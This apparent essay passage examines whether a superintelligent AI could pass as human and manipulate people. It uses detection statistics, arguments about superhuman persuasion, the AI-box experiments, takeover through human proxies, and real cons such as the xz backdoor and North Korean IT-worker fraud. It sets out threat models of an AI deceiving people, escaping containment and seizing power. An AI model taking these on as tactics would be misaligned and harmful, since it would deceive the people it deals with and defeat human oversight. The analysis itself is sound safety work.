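The calculations assume a judge who knows exactly how both sources write, which real judges don't. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that people who build detectors can at least query AI systems and study their output. They couldn't do this with a superintelligence that kept its writing hidden, so a judge would have to look for departures from human writing without knowing which ones to expect.

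The calculations also assume that the judge starts with even odds of facing a human or an AI. In Schnell's example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and AI essays, but only 1% of the essays it checks come from an AI. Out of 10,000 essays, it flags 95 of the 100 AI ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. A judge can overcome long odds by keeping a running tally of the evidence and waiting until it passes some threshold. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) reports tests of this method on streams of text, where it picked out language models even though human and machine scores overlapped substantially. But a judge who starts with a 1 in 100 chance of facing an AI, instead of even odds, needs on average about two and a half times as many messages to become 95% sure. Most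 people who get an email from a stranger don't keep a tally, because they trust by default.

Messages are also not independent, because both people and machines repeat themselves within a thread. If messages come in threads of ten, and every message in a thread either has the habit or lacks it, then 800 messages provide only as much evidence as 80 independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text and find that the judge needs more text in that case.

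However, dependence between messages can also help the judge. Suppose half of all people always sign off with "Cheers" and the other half never do. A machine that signs off this way in a random half of its messages matches the human average, so the judge can't tell it from a person by one message. After ten messages it is almost certain to be exposed, because a real person would have done the same thing every time, and the machine has only a 1 in 512 chance of doing so. To last, an imitator has to keep to the habits of one person.

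### A stranger or someone the target knows

Choosing one person to imitate also makes the task easier because nobody writes like the average human. A schoolchild in an exam writes very differently from a scientist working in her second language. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector whose users select which of eight categories a text belongs to, because its scores for human writing vary so much between categories.

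Garland calculates how much this variety limits the judge. Suppose a university wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a TV of 0.05 from it. Any detector that looks at one text can then catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of the AI's essays. This limit holds however different the AI is from most students, because the 1% cap also protects the student who writes most like it.

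An imitator posing as a stranger benefits in the same way, which is an important exception to the rule that more messages help the judge. Suppose the imitator poses as a supplier in another country. If a real person might well write exactly like this supplier, a thousand more emails in the same style give the judge no more evidence either way.

An impostor posing as someone the target knows can be detected much sooner, because the judge can compare the messages with that person's own. Suppose a colleague begins 60% of her messages without a greeting, and an impostor does so in 30%. That rate wouldn't expose an impostor posing as a stranger, because many real people share it. Measured against this colleague, BC is about 0.953, and fewer than fifty messages are enough to guarantee 95% accuracy from that habit alone. Garland suggests that universities build profiles of their students' writing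 from several pieces of work, which would let assessors make the same kind of comparison.

The impostor may also have old messages to learn from. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that machine text could in principle come very close to a person's style, given enough samples of that person's writing. The proof rests on strong assumptions, including that a single number can describe how the person's writing differs from a model's. It also covers only how someone phrases particular content, and a colleague would notice wrong content too.

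A judge who suspects something can also ask questions. In Schnell's analysis, choosing each question in light of earlier answers can never make the judge's best strategy worse, and it may make it much better, because she can pick questions on which the two sources would differ. Asking "What did we argue about on the train?" might distinguish a colleague from an impostor faster than exchanging many greetings would. If the judge has no shared past to ask about, she can use French's rating questions for the same purpose.

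If the imitator learns that the judge is counting pleasantries, it can stop using them, though the ones it has already sent are still in her inbox. But it may never find out, because she has no reason to tell it and a program that scans her mail doesn't alert the sender.

### Long relationships and brief contacts

An imitator sending twenty messages a day would take forty days to send the 800 in the first example, and over two years to send the 17,300 needed for the one-point difference. If a plan depends on deceiving the same people for years, a vigilant judge with the right software therefore has a good chance of catching all but a very close imitation, particularly if the imitator claims to be somebody they know. An organisation that keeps its messages can also run a better detector on them later, but neither method works unless somebody checks.

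Brief contact favours the imitator. Someone who gets a single email asking for her password has to decide before she can collect more evidence, and in the first example a judgment based on one look is nearly a coin toss. An AI that needs only one act of compliance from each person could email 800 people once each, giving each of them almost no evidence. Their email provider would have as much evidence as the judge in the first example, but only if it could link the 800 messages, which would seem to come from different people, to one sender.

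## The argument that a superintelligence would out-persuade any human

An AI that passes as human would still have to persuade people to give it a password or transfer money. Those who expect a superintelligence to succeed argue that persuasion is a skill, that some humans are far better at it than others, and that a superintelligence would be better than any of them.

Scott Alexander makes this argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Alexander is a blogger who helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He thinks charisma is a normal human ability. In his view, some people have more of it, probably because they learn more from each social encounter, and a superintelligent AI could learn quickly too. He would find it odd if a machine could design starships but not handle a conversation. He imagines such an AI on a video call,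 with the most attractive face you have ever seen.

This reasoning assumes that a general ability to learn carries over to dealing with people, rather than defining superintelligence to include social skill. The assumption is plausible, but Alexander doesn't show that it's true. His team only weakly predicted superhuman persuasion, and he says the scenario would turn out much the same without it.

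### How much room there is above the best human

Alexander argues that we should expect a superintelligence to be more persuasive than any human, though matching the best human persuaders would already make it formidable. He places Bill Clinton at the far end of a bell curve for charisma, as Usain Bolt is at the far end of one for running. If the laws of nature stopped everyone at 15 miles an hour, many fit people would run at exactly that speed and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so his speed reflects how many humans there are, and a larger population would have a faster fastest runner. Alexander concludes that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on charisma lay exactly where Clinton is.

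The arithmetic supports him on population. On a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) Ten times as many people would raise the record to about 6.7. A ceiling inside the human range would also leave a crowd of people stuck at it:

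| Ceiling, in standard deviations above average | Living people we'd expect to find stuck at it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | almost certainly none |

But we have no precise measure of charisma, so eight people tied for first place in the world would be hard to notice, and a ceiling at 7 would leave no trace at all. The curve is evidence against a ceiling well below the best humans, but it doesn't show whether the actual ceiling is slightly or enormously above them.

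How far human runners fall short of the maximum speed depends on which limit you pick. Alexander compares Bolt with the speed of light, which is millions of times faster. A cheetah, which has to use legs as Bolt does, is only about twice as fast as he is. Similarly, a persuader has to work through a listener, and that may limit it more than any lack of talent does.

How far a superintelligence could surpass the best human persuaders must also depend on the request. If the best human canvasser gets 60% of people to sign a petition, a perfect one can't even double that. If the best con artist gets one person in a hundred to hand over their savings, a perfect one might do a hundred times better. Plots against humanity mostly involve requests like the con artist's, so in principle there is a lot of room for improvement. But people disagree about whether any words would persuade the other ninety-nine.

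### Many persuaders in one machine

Alexander also argues that a superintelligence could be superhumanly persuasive without any skill that people lack. Great persuaders have different strengths, such as Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's cultish inspiration, and he argues that a superintelligence could at least combine them. People also respond to different kinds of persuasion. A reader who would have found Jobs absurd probably has a favourite writer whose clear thinking earns their trust.

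Suppose there are ten styles of persuasion, and each works on 15% of people, independently of the others. Then about 80% of people would fall for at least one style (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A machine that picked the right style for each person would persuade far more people than any human who specialized in one style, even if it were no better than the specialists at their own styles.

That result depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that different people fall for different styles. If the same trusting 15% fall for all ten, combining them adds nothing. The second is that the machine can tell which style to use before it starts, since people are harder to approach again after a failed attempt. Style also doesn't fully explain why these people were persuasive, since Bismarck, for example, had the Prussian army behind him.

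A machine could also talk to many people at once. One commenter under the blog post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that scale and cost are what matter. Bribes work, but a briber eventually runs out of money, whereas talking costs a machine very little.

### Treating the brain as an insecure system

According to *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the standard reply to proposals to keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer is that humans are not secure systems. On this view, the AI would be more like a security researcher than a brilliant salesman whom a stubborn customer can simply refuse. It would treat the brain as a system made of parts and search for any input that produces the intended result.

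Computer security gives some reason to distrust the feeling that something can't be done. Researchers recovered a 378-bit secret key from a Samsung phone by using an iPhone to film the power light on a pair of speakers. The speakers shared a USB hub with the phone, and the light flickered imperceptibly as the phone's processor drew more or less power. Others have repeatedly read memory cells at high speed to alter data in neighbouring cells that their program had no permission to touch. Most people would have called both attacks impossible. Yudkowsky thinks someone who can't imagine an argument that would change his mind may be making the same mistake, because such an argument could exist even if his brain hasn't found it yet.

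Human minds also fail any standard like those for software. No brain reliably rejects invalid arguments, and bad ideas spread from person to person. Stubbornness may not help, because it is predictable. A man who is proud of never believing a machine might decide that he can safely talk to one for as long as he likes, and those conversations may be enough for it to manipulate him.

For most people and most requests, it is quite likely that some message exists that would persuade them. Finding it is much harder, because even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10³⁰⁰ possible hundred-word messages. An attacker who wants to break into a phone can buy the same model, try a thousand attacks on it, and expect whatever works to work on the target's phone too. An AI trying to manipulate a finance director has no copy of her to practise on. It would have to model her from what it knows,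 and each failed attempt on her could make her suspicious.

The attacker also has to be able to use a weakness for its own aims. Someone who believes in astrology has accepted a bad argument, but that doesn't give anyone a way to make him transfer money.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate the point by playing an imprisoned AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI could talk him into releasing it. The two talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum.

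Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after two games, though he says he followed the AI's side of them in both. The person playing the AI can't offer the gatekeeper anything or threaten him in real life. Tricking him into typing "You are out" doesn't count, because he has to decide to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he can refuse for any reason or none and can even drop out of character. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say "here it is", and both must assume the cure works.

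Yudkowsky won both of these games, against Nathan Russell in March with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July with $20. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. These later players seemed to him more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

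Yudkowsky has published no transcripts. The rules forbid either player from revealing what happened unless both agree, so that nobody can read the winning argument and claim it wouldn't have worked on them. His only hint is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

When Yudkowsky announced the rules on a mailing list, Michael Wiik replied that such games would prove nothing, since the person playing the AI could lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the gatekeeper decides what breaks the rules and has to announce publicly that he let the AI out. That guards against a dishonest AI player but not against two players who had agreed on the result beforehand, although there's no evidence that any did.

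Three wins in five games are weak evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity, the results would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the gatekeepers were actually a few people who liked arguing about AI on the internet. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the claim that a determined person can always say no, because at least two people who expected to refuse said yes to a human being.

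It's much less clear what the gatekeepers were agreeing to. A gatekeeper in the first two games risked $10 or $20, and nothing dangerous would get out if he gave in. One popular guess is that Yudkowsky argued that a win would make the public take the dangers of AI more seriously. People disagree about whether the ban on real-life inducements rules out this argument. If he won that way, the gatekeeper was helping a cause he cared about and never faced the decision a real gatekeeper would face. Only a transcript could settle this. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, suggested having outsiders question each gatekeeper in public before the game, which would at least have shown how firm he was.

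A real AI would also have advantages that the rules denied to Yudkowsky. It could offer money or spend months on persuasion. He also points out that if security were lax, it could ignore the official gatekeeper and persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone. He proposed harder versions in which the AI has to win over a committee whose members can report what it says to them, but he left those for others to try. Those versions would have been closer to the problem of keeping many people at work on a long project.

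### Luck and evolution

The persuaders on Alexander's list are all famous because they succeeded, and success takes luck as well as skill. Most famous politicians rise to power only once or twice, in one country, so it's hard to tell whether they were gifted or lucky. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level their results may depend more on finding the right customers and trying often. Even hypnotists seem to rely on subjects who want to go along with them.

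We can overestimate a successful person's skill if we overlook luck. In a simple model where skill and luck contribute equally to success, the best estimate of skill for a man whose success is 6 standard deviations above average is only about 4.2 standard deviations above average. Nearly 90,000 living people would be at least that skilled, and most of them are unknown because they were less lucky.

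If real life is anything like this, Clinton and Jobs are poor measures of what talent alone can do. A machine could still be much more talented than either of them, but talent would make less difference, and the machine would often have to wait for an opening. It could wait, since it wouldn't grow old and could try in many places at once. The finding about salespeople therefore helps the case for AI persuasion about as much as it hurts it.

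Evolution gives a different reason for doubt. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, unlike proving theorems, so humans may be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. But this is mainly a reason to expect machines to overtake us in mathematics first. Human persuaders still forget names, get tired, and can hold only one conversation at a time. In the text conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information than a person could type in the same time, an ability that natural selection for persuasiveness would not have given humans.

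### Practice on live people

Today's models are trained to predict what someone is likely to say next and to give answers people like. They get much less practice at trying to influence what a person does and seeing whether it worked. A developer who wanted to train a highly persuasive model could hire people for it to practise on, but that would be expensive. Having models practise on each other would be cheaper, but may teach them only how to persuade other models.

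Success is also hard to measure. Suppose one way of making a request works on 50% of people and another works on 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a developer needs about 9,800 conversations using each version. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, and some of its users will write that they've been convinced. However, these users chose to have the conversation, and someone who says he is convinced may not act on it. If success means that a person is still helping after a year, each attempt takes a year to measure, and no company has thousands of attempts tracked for that long.

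This is a good reason to expect today's training methods to produce AIs that are better at debating than at conspiring. It applies less well to a superintelligence, which might learn from far fewer examples, as Alexander expects, or work out from everything it has read what practice would have taught it. A superintelligence might also need less social skill. A doctor with a poor bedside manner persuades patients to take their pills because she knows more than they do and is usually right.

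### People who push back

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we suppose. If believing others had usually harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening. People instead have what he calls open vigilance, which means they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier concludes that propaganda and political campaigns change few minds, and work best when they tell people what they already tend to think. He adds that many of the false beliefs people profess have little effect on what they do. In 2016 many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but hardly any of them did anything about it, apart from one man who went there with a rifle to free the children.

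Much of this evidence concerns mass persuasion, in which everyone gets the same message. An AI could write a different message for each person, and might have read years of that person's correspondence first. This possibility weakens Mercier's case but doesn't overturn it, because people would still apply the same checks to a tailored message.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* offers a better reply. The forum post accepts that people tend to believe what they have an incentive to believe, and argues that a useful AI gives them an incentive to believe it. An official who uses the AI has had good advice from it before, her colleagues rely on it too, and if she double-checks everything she will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't. If the AI also chooses what she reads, she may never see a correction. According to the post, a habit of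 actively checking claims would be the hardest defence to get round, but few officials are likely to have one.

Mercier's theory predicts much the same thing. Someone who judges a source by its record should believe an adviser that has been right a hundred times. This kind of vigilance therefore protects people fairly well against a stranger with a strange request, but badly against a trusted adviser that has waited for the right moment to lie. The post's argument assumes, however, that nobody has taken precautions. A second AI that wanted to expose the first could make a large difference, though according to the post it probably would not be well placed to do so.

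People also adapt as a group. Those who have heard about a trick behave differently the next time, whereas a flaw in an operating system remains until somebody fixes it. Many people have already learned to recognise AI-written text and ignore it. Rivals for power also watch each other closely and tend to unite against anyone whose power grows too quickly. But people can adapt only after somebody notices the trick and the news spreads, so adaptation is a better defence against a scam that an AI repeats ten thousand times than against a lie it tells a minister once.

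The researcher Adam Elkus makes a more general complaint in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for the real-world obstacles that plans run into, and observes that in stories of AI takeover only the humans face it. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin was a dictator with an army, but he still couldn't get what he wanted from people. He planned the invasion with a few close associates and depended on informants, spies and officers, who told their superiors what they wanted to hear.

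An AI that relied on human helpers would have the same trouble. Some would lie about what they had done, and others would take its money and disappear. Elkus notes that Uber and Lyft drivers once banded together to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares. An AI that got its information from the internet would also have to deal with a lot of fake material.

Elkus's example of the Covid-19 pandemic is weaker. He says that public health bodies had enormous resources and still couldn't get Americans to wear masks. But they needed nearly everybody to comply for months, and a plot may need only a few people, whom the plotter can choose. He also claims that intelligence doesn't make us any better at getting what we want from people. Putin's failure can't establish that, since a cleverer planner might have known that his informants were flattering him. Elkus says that his objections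 don't decisively refute the takeover stories, but they do show that a plan is poor if it needs many people to do exactly as they are told, however clever the planner is.

### Human levels of influence, through human proxies

Most of these objections concern persuasion beyond anything humans have managed. Several of them don't apply to the weaker claim that human-level persuasion would be enough. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler each gained control of a large state with human abilities, and dictators have since been able to order the building of whole industries and nuclear weapons. An AI might need no more power than that until it had robots to replace its helpers. It could gain this power through ambitious people, by helping them with strategy, speeches and information about their rivals. It could rely less on luck by supporting several people and concentrating on those who made progress.

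An AI that worked through human proxies wouldn't have to pass as human. The proxies could know that an AI was advising them and welcome the help. They would supply the face, personal history and physical presence that an AI lacks. Some users already act on behalf of chatbots without being promised power.

History shows that human levels of influence can be enough to take over a state, but not that anyone can do it on purpose. The argument starts from men who succeeded and leaves out everyone equally ambitious who ended up in prison or in obscurity. Its defenders reply that luck can't be the whole story, because dictators wanted power far more openly than most people do, and Lenin and Hitler described their plans in writing years in advance. This suggests that ambition is necessary for taking power, but it doesn't show how often ambitious people succeed.

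To know the odds, we would have to count the failures, which nobody can do precisely. If one in 2,000 people with Lenin's ambition and ability came to rule a country, and an AI's help made each of them twenty times as likely to succeed, each proxy would have a 1% chance. The AI would then need about seventy proxies for an even chance that at least one succeeds. If each also had a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one of the seventy exposed it. Different guesses would give very different answers, but more proxies mean more people who could talk, and exposure might ruin the prospects of all the others.

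The AI would also have to keep control of whichever proxy succeeded. Before taking power, the proxy needs the AI's advice and has little to lose by following it. Afterwards he commands an army and a secret police, and he may well want to switch off the one adviser that knows how he took power. That would be hard if the AI already ran his surveillance and wrote his orders, but he would first have had to trust it with both.

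## What con artists and impostors show

A superintelligence that needed human helpers would have to do many things that swindlers and impostors already do with ordinary human abilities. Their cases are evidence of what a deceiver needs at each step, and how much of that is the ability to act like a convincing person.

### The stages of a confidence game

In a confidence game, or con, the victim hands over his money willingly because he trusts the swindler. The classic account is David Maurer's *The Big Con* (1940). Maurer, an English professor who studied criminals' slang, learned about the trade largely from con men. He describes the big cons as "carefully rehearsed plays" in which everybody except the victim knows his part.

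In one of them, the wire, the gang convinces a rich traveller that it can get the results of horse races before the bookmakers do. It goes roughly like this:

1. **Choosing the target.** A man called the roper finds a stranger with money. Gangs preferred visitors from out of town, because the police they bribed wanted them to leave the locals alone.
2. **Building trust.** The roper befriends the stranger and takes him to the inside man, who poses as a telegraph official able to hold back the results. The inside man may have to manage him for days or weeks.
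3. **The small early win.** The target places a modest bet in a fake betting shop and collects his winnings. Con men call this the convincer.
4. **The large request.** He goes home to fetch a much bigger sum (the send) and loses all of it (the touch).
5. **Keeping the victim quiet.** The gang gets rid of him (the blow-off) and squares the police (the fix). He also thought he was cheating the bookmakers, so he can't complain without admitting it.

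The psychologist Maria Konnikova describes the same stages in *The Confidence Game* (2016). She argues that by the later stages victims have invested so much that they do most of the persuading themselves, and that they usually keep quiet without being asked. Her book is for general readers, and these claims are plausible generalisations from cases rather than measured results.

Healy (2002), in *Cooling the Mark Out*, quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman on the second stage. A con man often works where his clients know that someone might try to swindle them, so he has to avoid looking like a swindler. An honest merchant there has to do the same, so a client who watches closely learns little about which of them he is dealing with. Goffman's well-known 1952 paper is about the last stage, in which the con men help the victim accept his loss so that he doesn't make trouble.

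Little of this depends on exceptional charm. The gang picks a suitable person, pays out some real money, and surrounds him with people who all tell the same story. An AI could research targets and pay out small sums without pretending to be anyone. The fake betting shop would be harder to reproduce, because Maurer's gangs filled it with accomplices the victim could see. But an AI that dealt with its target only online could play all the accomplices itself.

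### The "Jia Tan" identity

Somebody did almost exactly that to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained xz, a file compression program that many Linux systems include. Collin had designed its file format with others' help in the 2000s. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a stranger using the name Jia Tan sent him a harmless change to the code in October 2021, and more followed.

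In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining by email that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, though Collin had by then accepted four of Tan's changes. Another emailer, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens wrote that he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so both identities were probably invented to put pressure on Collin.

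About a week after Ens's suggestion, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Tan could add code directly, without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan did ordinary maintenance for more than a year, and in February 2024 hid a backdoor among files used for testing. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on certain Linux systems without logging in.

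The stages are close to Maurer's. The target was an overstretched man with nobody to share the work. The early win was free, competent help, which did benefit Collin. The large request came mainly from the supporting cast, so Tan never had to seem pushy. When a testing tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor, Tan published a fake fix to distract attention and then corrected the backdoor itself.

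Posing as Jia Tan took little imitation. Collin and the other developers saw code and short technical emails, and people who write these rarely say much about themselves. One change went out under the name "Jia Cheong Tan", and nobody seems to have found this suspicious. Over two years Tan sent enough text to give a vigilant judge plenty of evidence, but there was no real Jia Tan to compare it with.

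Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor through a performance problem, not through doubts about Tan's identity. He noticed that logins had become slow and were using a surprising amount of processing power, TechTarget reported, and he traced the problem to xz. By then, about five weeks after Tan added it, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used operating systems. A more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

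The case supports the view that a capable AI could gain the trust of strangers, because Tan earned trust mostly through good work. An AI that programmed well would hardly have to pretend while building that trust. However, it would have to keep doing useful work for a long time before getting anything for itself, as Tan did in spending 28 months winning over one volunteer.

### North Korean workers under borrowed names

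The North Korean government has placed thousands of computer specialists in remote jobs abroad, where they work under false identities and send their wages home. One scheme run from Arizona used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 American businesses, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes another scheme, which used more than 80 identities to get jobs at over 100 companies between 2021 and 2024. One of the workers obtained restricted military data from a defence contractor in California.

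Once hired, these workers do ordinary jobs. Fortune describes them writing and testing code, chatting with colleagues and joining video meetings. Some of the arrangements last for years. In a separate Justice Department case, an American company owner named Prince helped at least three North Koreans hold remote jobs over about four years.

A stolen identity gives the worker a real person's records, which can pass a background check. The employer has never met that person, so they can't notice any difference. An American accomplice keeps the company's laptop at home, with remote-access equipment attached, so the worker appears to be in the United States.

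The scheme also uses hired people to pass checks that require a body. According to an FBI advisory cited in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews, and provide fingerprints and even urine samples. They pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria to do the work itself for a fraction of the salary. The impostor then does little except organise other people, which an AI could do by text.

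The FBI (2025) advises employers to ask applicants for specific details about where they live and where they studied, and to do as much of the hiring as possible in person. The questions are a practical test for a shared human background. An AI that had read a great deal about Ohio might answer them better than a programmer in China does. In-person checks would stop the AI unless it, too, hired a stand-in.

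In these cases, the workers' American helpers come closest to serving a deceiver over a long period. Most of those whom prosecutors describe knew they were hiding something and did it for money, though the Justice Department says the North Koreans also use people who don't know what they are part of. Kejia Wang, who managed the American side of a scheme that used more than 80 identities, travelled to China to discuss it with people including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He and five others received nearly $700,000 in total. The lasting service in these cases therefore depended heavily on payment, sometimes accompanied by threats. According to the FBI, North Koreans have threatened violence to get paid after a company caught them.

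Impostors already use AI for some of their deception. Todd Hemmen, an FBI official, told a conference in July 2026 that the North Korean IT workers used AI "from application to employment", including for identity documents and fake video (IBTimes UK, *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*, 2026). He found it "a little bit baffling" that one of them had got through a federal agency's hiring process. His remarks don't show how many of the workers would have failed without AI, so they are weak evidence about what AI adds to a skilled human fraud.

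The authorities do catch people. Wang got nine years in prison, and in September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 devices. But the security firm CrowdStrike was finding about two new cases a day that month. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that these are probably only a small share of the total.

### Frank Abagnale

Frank Abagnale, one of the most famous impostors, may have done very little of what he is famous for. He has said that in his teens and early twenties he passed as an airline pilot, a hospital doctor in Georgia, a lawyer in Louisiana and a professor at Brigham Young University, and that he cashed more than $2 million in bad cheques. His memoir became the 2002 film *Catch Me If You Can*. If the story were true, an untrained teenager could fool experts face to face in one profession after another, and passing as human and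 manipulating people would look fairly easy for a superintelligence.

The science writer Alan Logan checked the story against public records and newspapers. He says in WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story* that Abagnale spent most of those years in prison. Pretend Radio's *Javier Leiva Ambush interview with Frank Abagnale* reproduces Abagnale's New York State Archives prison card, which covers most of the time from age 17 to 20. (The programme gives two dates for his final release, a year apart, but only the earlier, December 1968, fits with his conviction in Baton Rouge two months later.) The cheques drawn on Pan Am that a court convicted him over totalled $1,448.60, though he claimed to have robbed the airline of $2.5 million.

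Abagnale told WHYY that he hadn't read Logan's book and didn't think it worthy of comment. When journalists challenged his story in the 1970s, he replied that the people they had spoken to were too embarrassed to admit that he had fooled them. Many victims do stay quiet out of embarrassment, but that can't explain the prison record that contradicts his story.

The deception that Logan could verify is smaller and more useful. Wearing a pilot's uniform, Abagnale befriended a flight attendant, Paula Parks, and followed her up and down the East Coast. Paula, who saw more of him than anyone else in her family did, came to distrust him. Her parents in Baton Rouge had met him once before he returned to their door without her, and they took him in out of kindness. He bought them flowers and dinners, partly with money from cheques he had stolen from them. The uniform and his connection to their daughter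 were enough to deceive them, since they had no need to test whether he could fly a plane.

His larger success was getting people to believe his story, which he told on national television from 1977. Two newspapers debunked it the next year, but few people outside their cities heard about it. The audience lost nothing by believing him, so they had no reason to check. Their belief is therefore poor evidence that a hospital or an airline would have been as easy to fool.

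### Why people seldom catch liars

Paula Parks's doubts didn't expose Abagnale, and nobody is known to have exposed Tan by noticing something suspicious in an email. Experiments suggest that this is normal. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. In a typical study, they judged sixteen strangers who each spoke for about 52 seconds, and half of the statements were false. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

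There also doesn't seem to be a minority with a gift for detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than luck would produce among so many people. Experienced judges of lies did no better than inexperienced ones.

Bond and DePaulo's results suggest that text does little to hide a lie, because people learn little from a liar's face and voice. People who watched silent video told lies from truths barely better than chance, at 50.5%, and those who also had sound reached 54%. People who read written transcripts did about as well as those who had sound or full video. Text does help an impostor who has the wrong face or accent, or no face at all.

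*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses two explanations for why people fail to detect lies. One is that they look for the wrong signs. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact out of guilt or fear. Most liars feel little of either, while an honest person who is afraid that nobody will believe her may fidget and look away. The other explanation is that liars and honest people behave so similarly that there are few differences to notice. An AI without human nervousness would benefit in both cases.

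According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, we believe what others tell us unless something makes us suspicious. He thinks this is worth the risk of being deceived, because believing people makes communication efficient and most of them are telling the truth.

A calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose that one message in a hundred is a lie, and that someone judges 10,000 messages exactly as well as the people in the experiments did. She catches 47 of the 100 lies but also mistakes 3,861 honest messages for lies. If she had believed every message, she would have been right 99% of the time. Trusting people therefore works well when lies are rare, but the few who do lie can exploit that trust.

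The psychologist Chris Street rejects the idea that people believe others by default. In his account, people make an informed guess from whatever information they have, and rely on context when they can learn little from a speaker's behaviour. They believe most strangers because most strangers are honest. When they expect lies, they lean towards disbelief, as police officers often do. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare their theories and find that they predict much the same behaviour.

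Street and Levine might still differ about warnings. Telling people that AI impostors have become common should make them warier of strangers in general if Street is right, but if Levine is right, the warning may do little unless they remember it when an impostor's message arrives. Either way, a deceiver does best by choosing a setting where most people are honest, such as a project run by volunteers.

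The 54% score in these experiments depends partly on how they were designed. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data and discusses the equal numbers of truths and lies used in nearly all the studies. People are better at recognising truths, so their overall score depends on the mix. With nine truths for every lie, the same people would have scored about 60%. The studies also asked people to look for lies, which may have made them more suspicious than they are in everyday life, where they would catch fewer.

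The volunteers also couldn't check anything, whether by phoning a former employer, looking up a prison record or waiting a year to see what happened. Such checks are how people uncovered the deceptions described above. The 54% therefore measures how well people judge a stranger's manner in under a minute. It is much weaker evidence of how well an employer or a colleague with time and a reason to investigate would detect deception, and it doesn't directly measure whether people would notice that a speaker isn't human.

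### Which cases get into the record

Konnikova points out in *The Confidence Game* that the best cons are never discovered. A history of cons therefore leaves out the greatest successes. It also leaves out most of the failures, because nobody writes about attempts that get no response, such as a stranger's ignored offer to help with some software.

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a con and 100 succeed. Thirty of the successes later come to light, and newspapers report five of the 900 failures. Someone who studied the 35 known cases would conclude that 86% of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 10%, and that every successful con is eventually exposed, when 70% never are. These numbers are invented, but both errors arise whenever failures go unreported and good cons stay hidden. We can therefore learn from known cases that a method is possible, but not how often it works or how long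 it usually lasts. We don't know, for example, whether Tan's backers tried the same thing on other projects.

Con men's own accounts also distort the evidence. Abagnale made himself sound far more gifted than the records suggest, and Maurer's informants had reasons to exaggerate their skill too.

Even with those cautions, the cases weaken the argument that an alien mind would give itself away. That argument rests on the idea that passing as human means behaving like a person in general, but the targets here tested only whether someone could fill a narrow role. Collin needed someone who could fix code, and the companies needed someone who could finish tasks and answer messages. Borrowed papers or other people's endorsements supplied much of the impostors' remaining credibility, and oddities went unnoticed or had an innocent explanation. None of the targets is known to have asked anything like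 French's questions about invented names.

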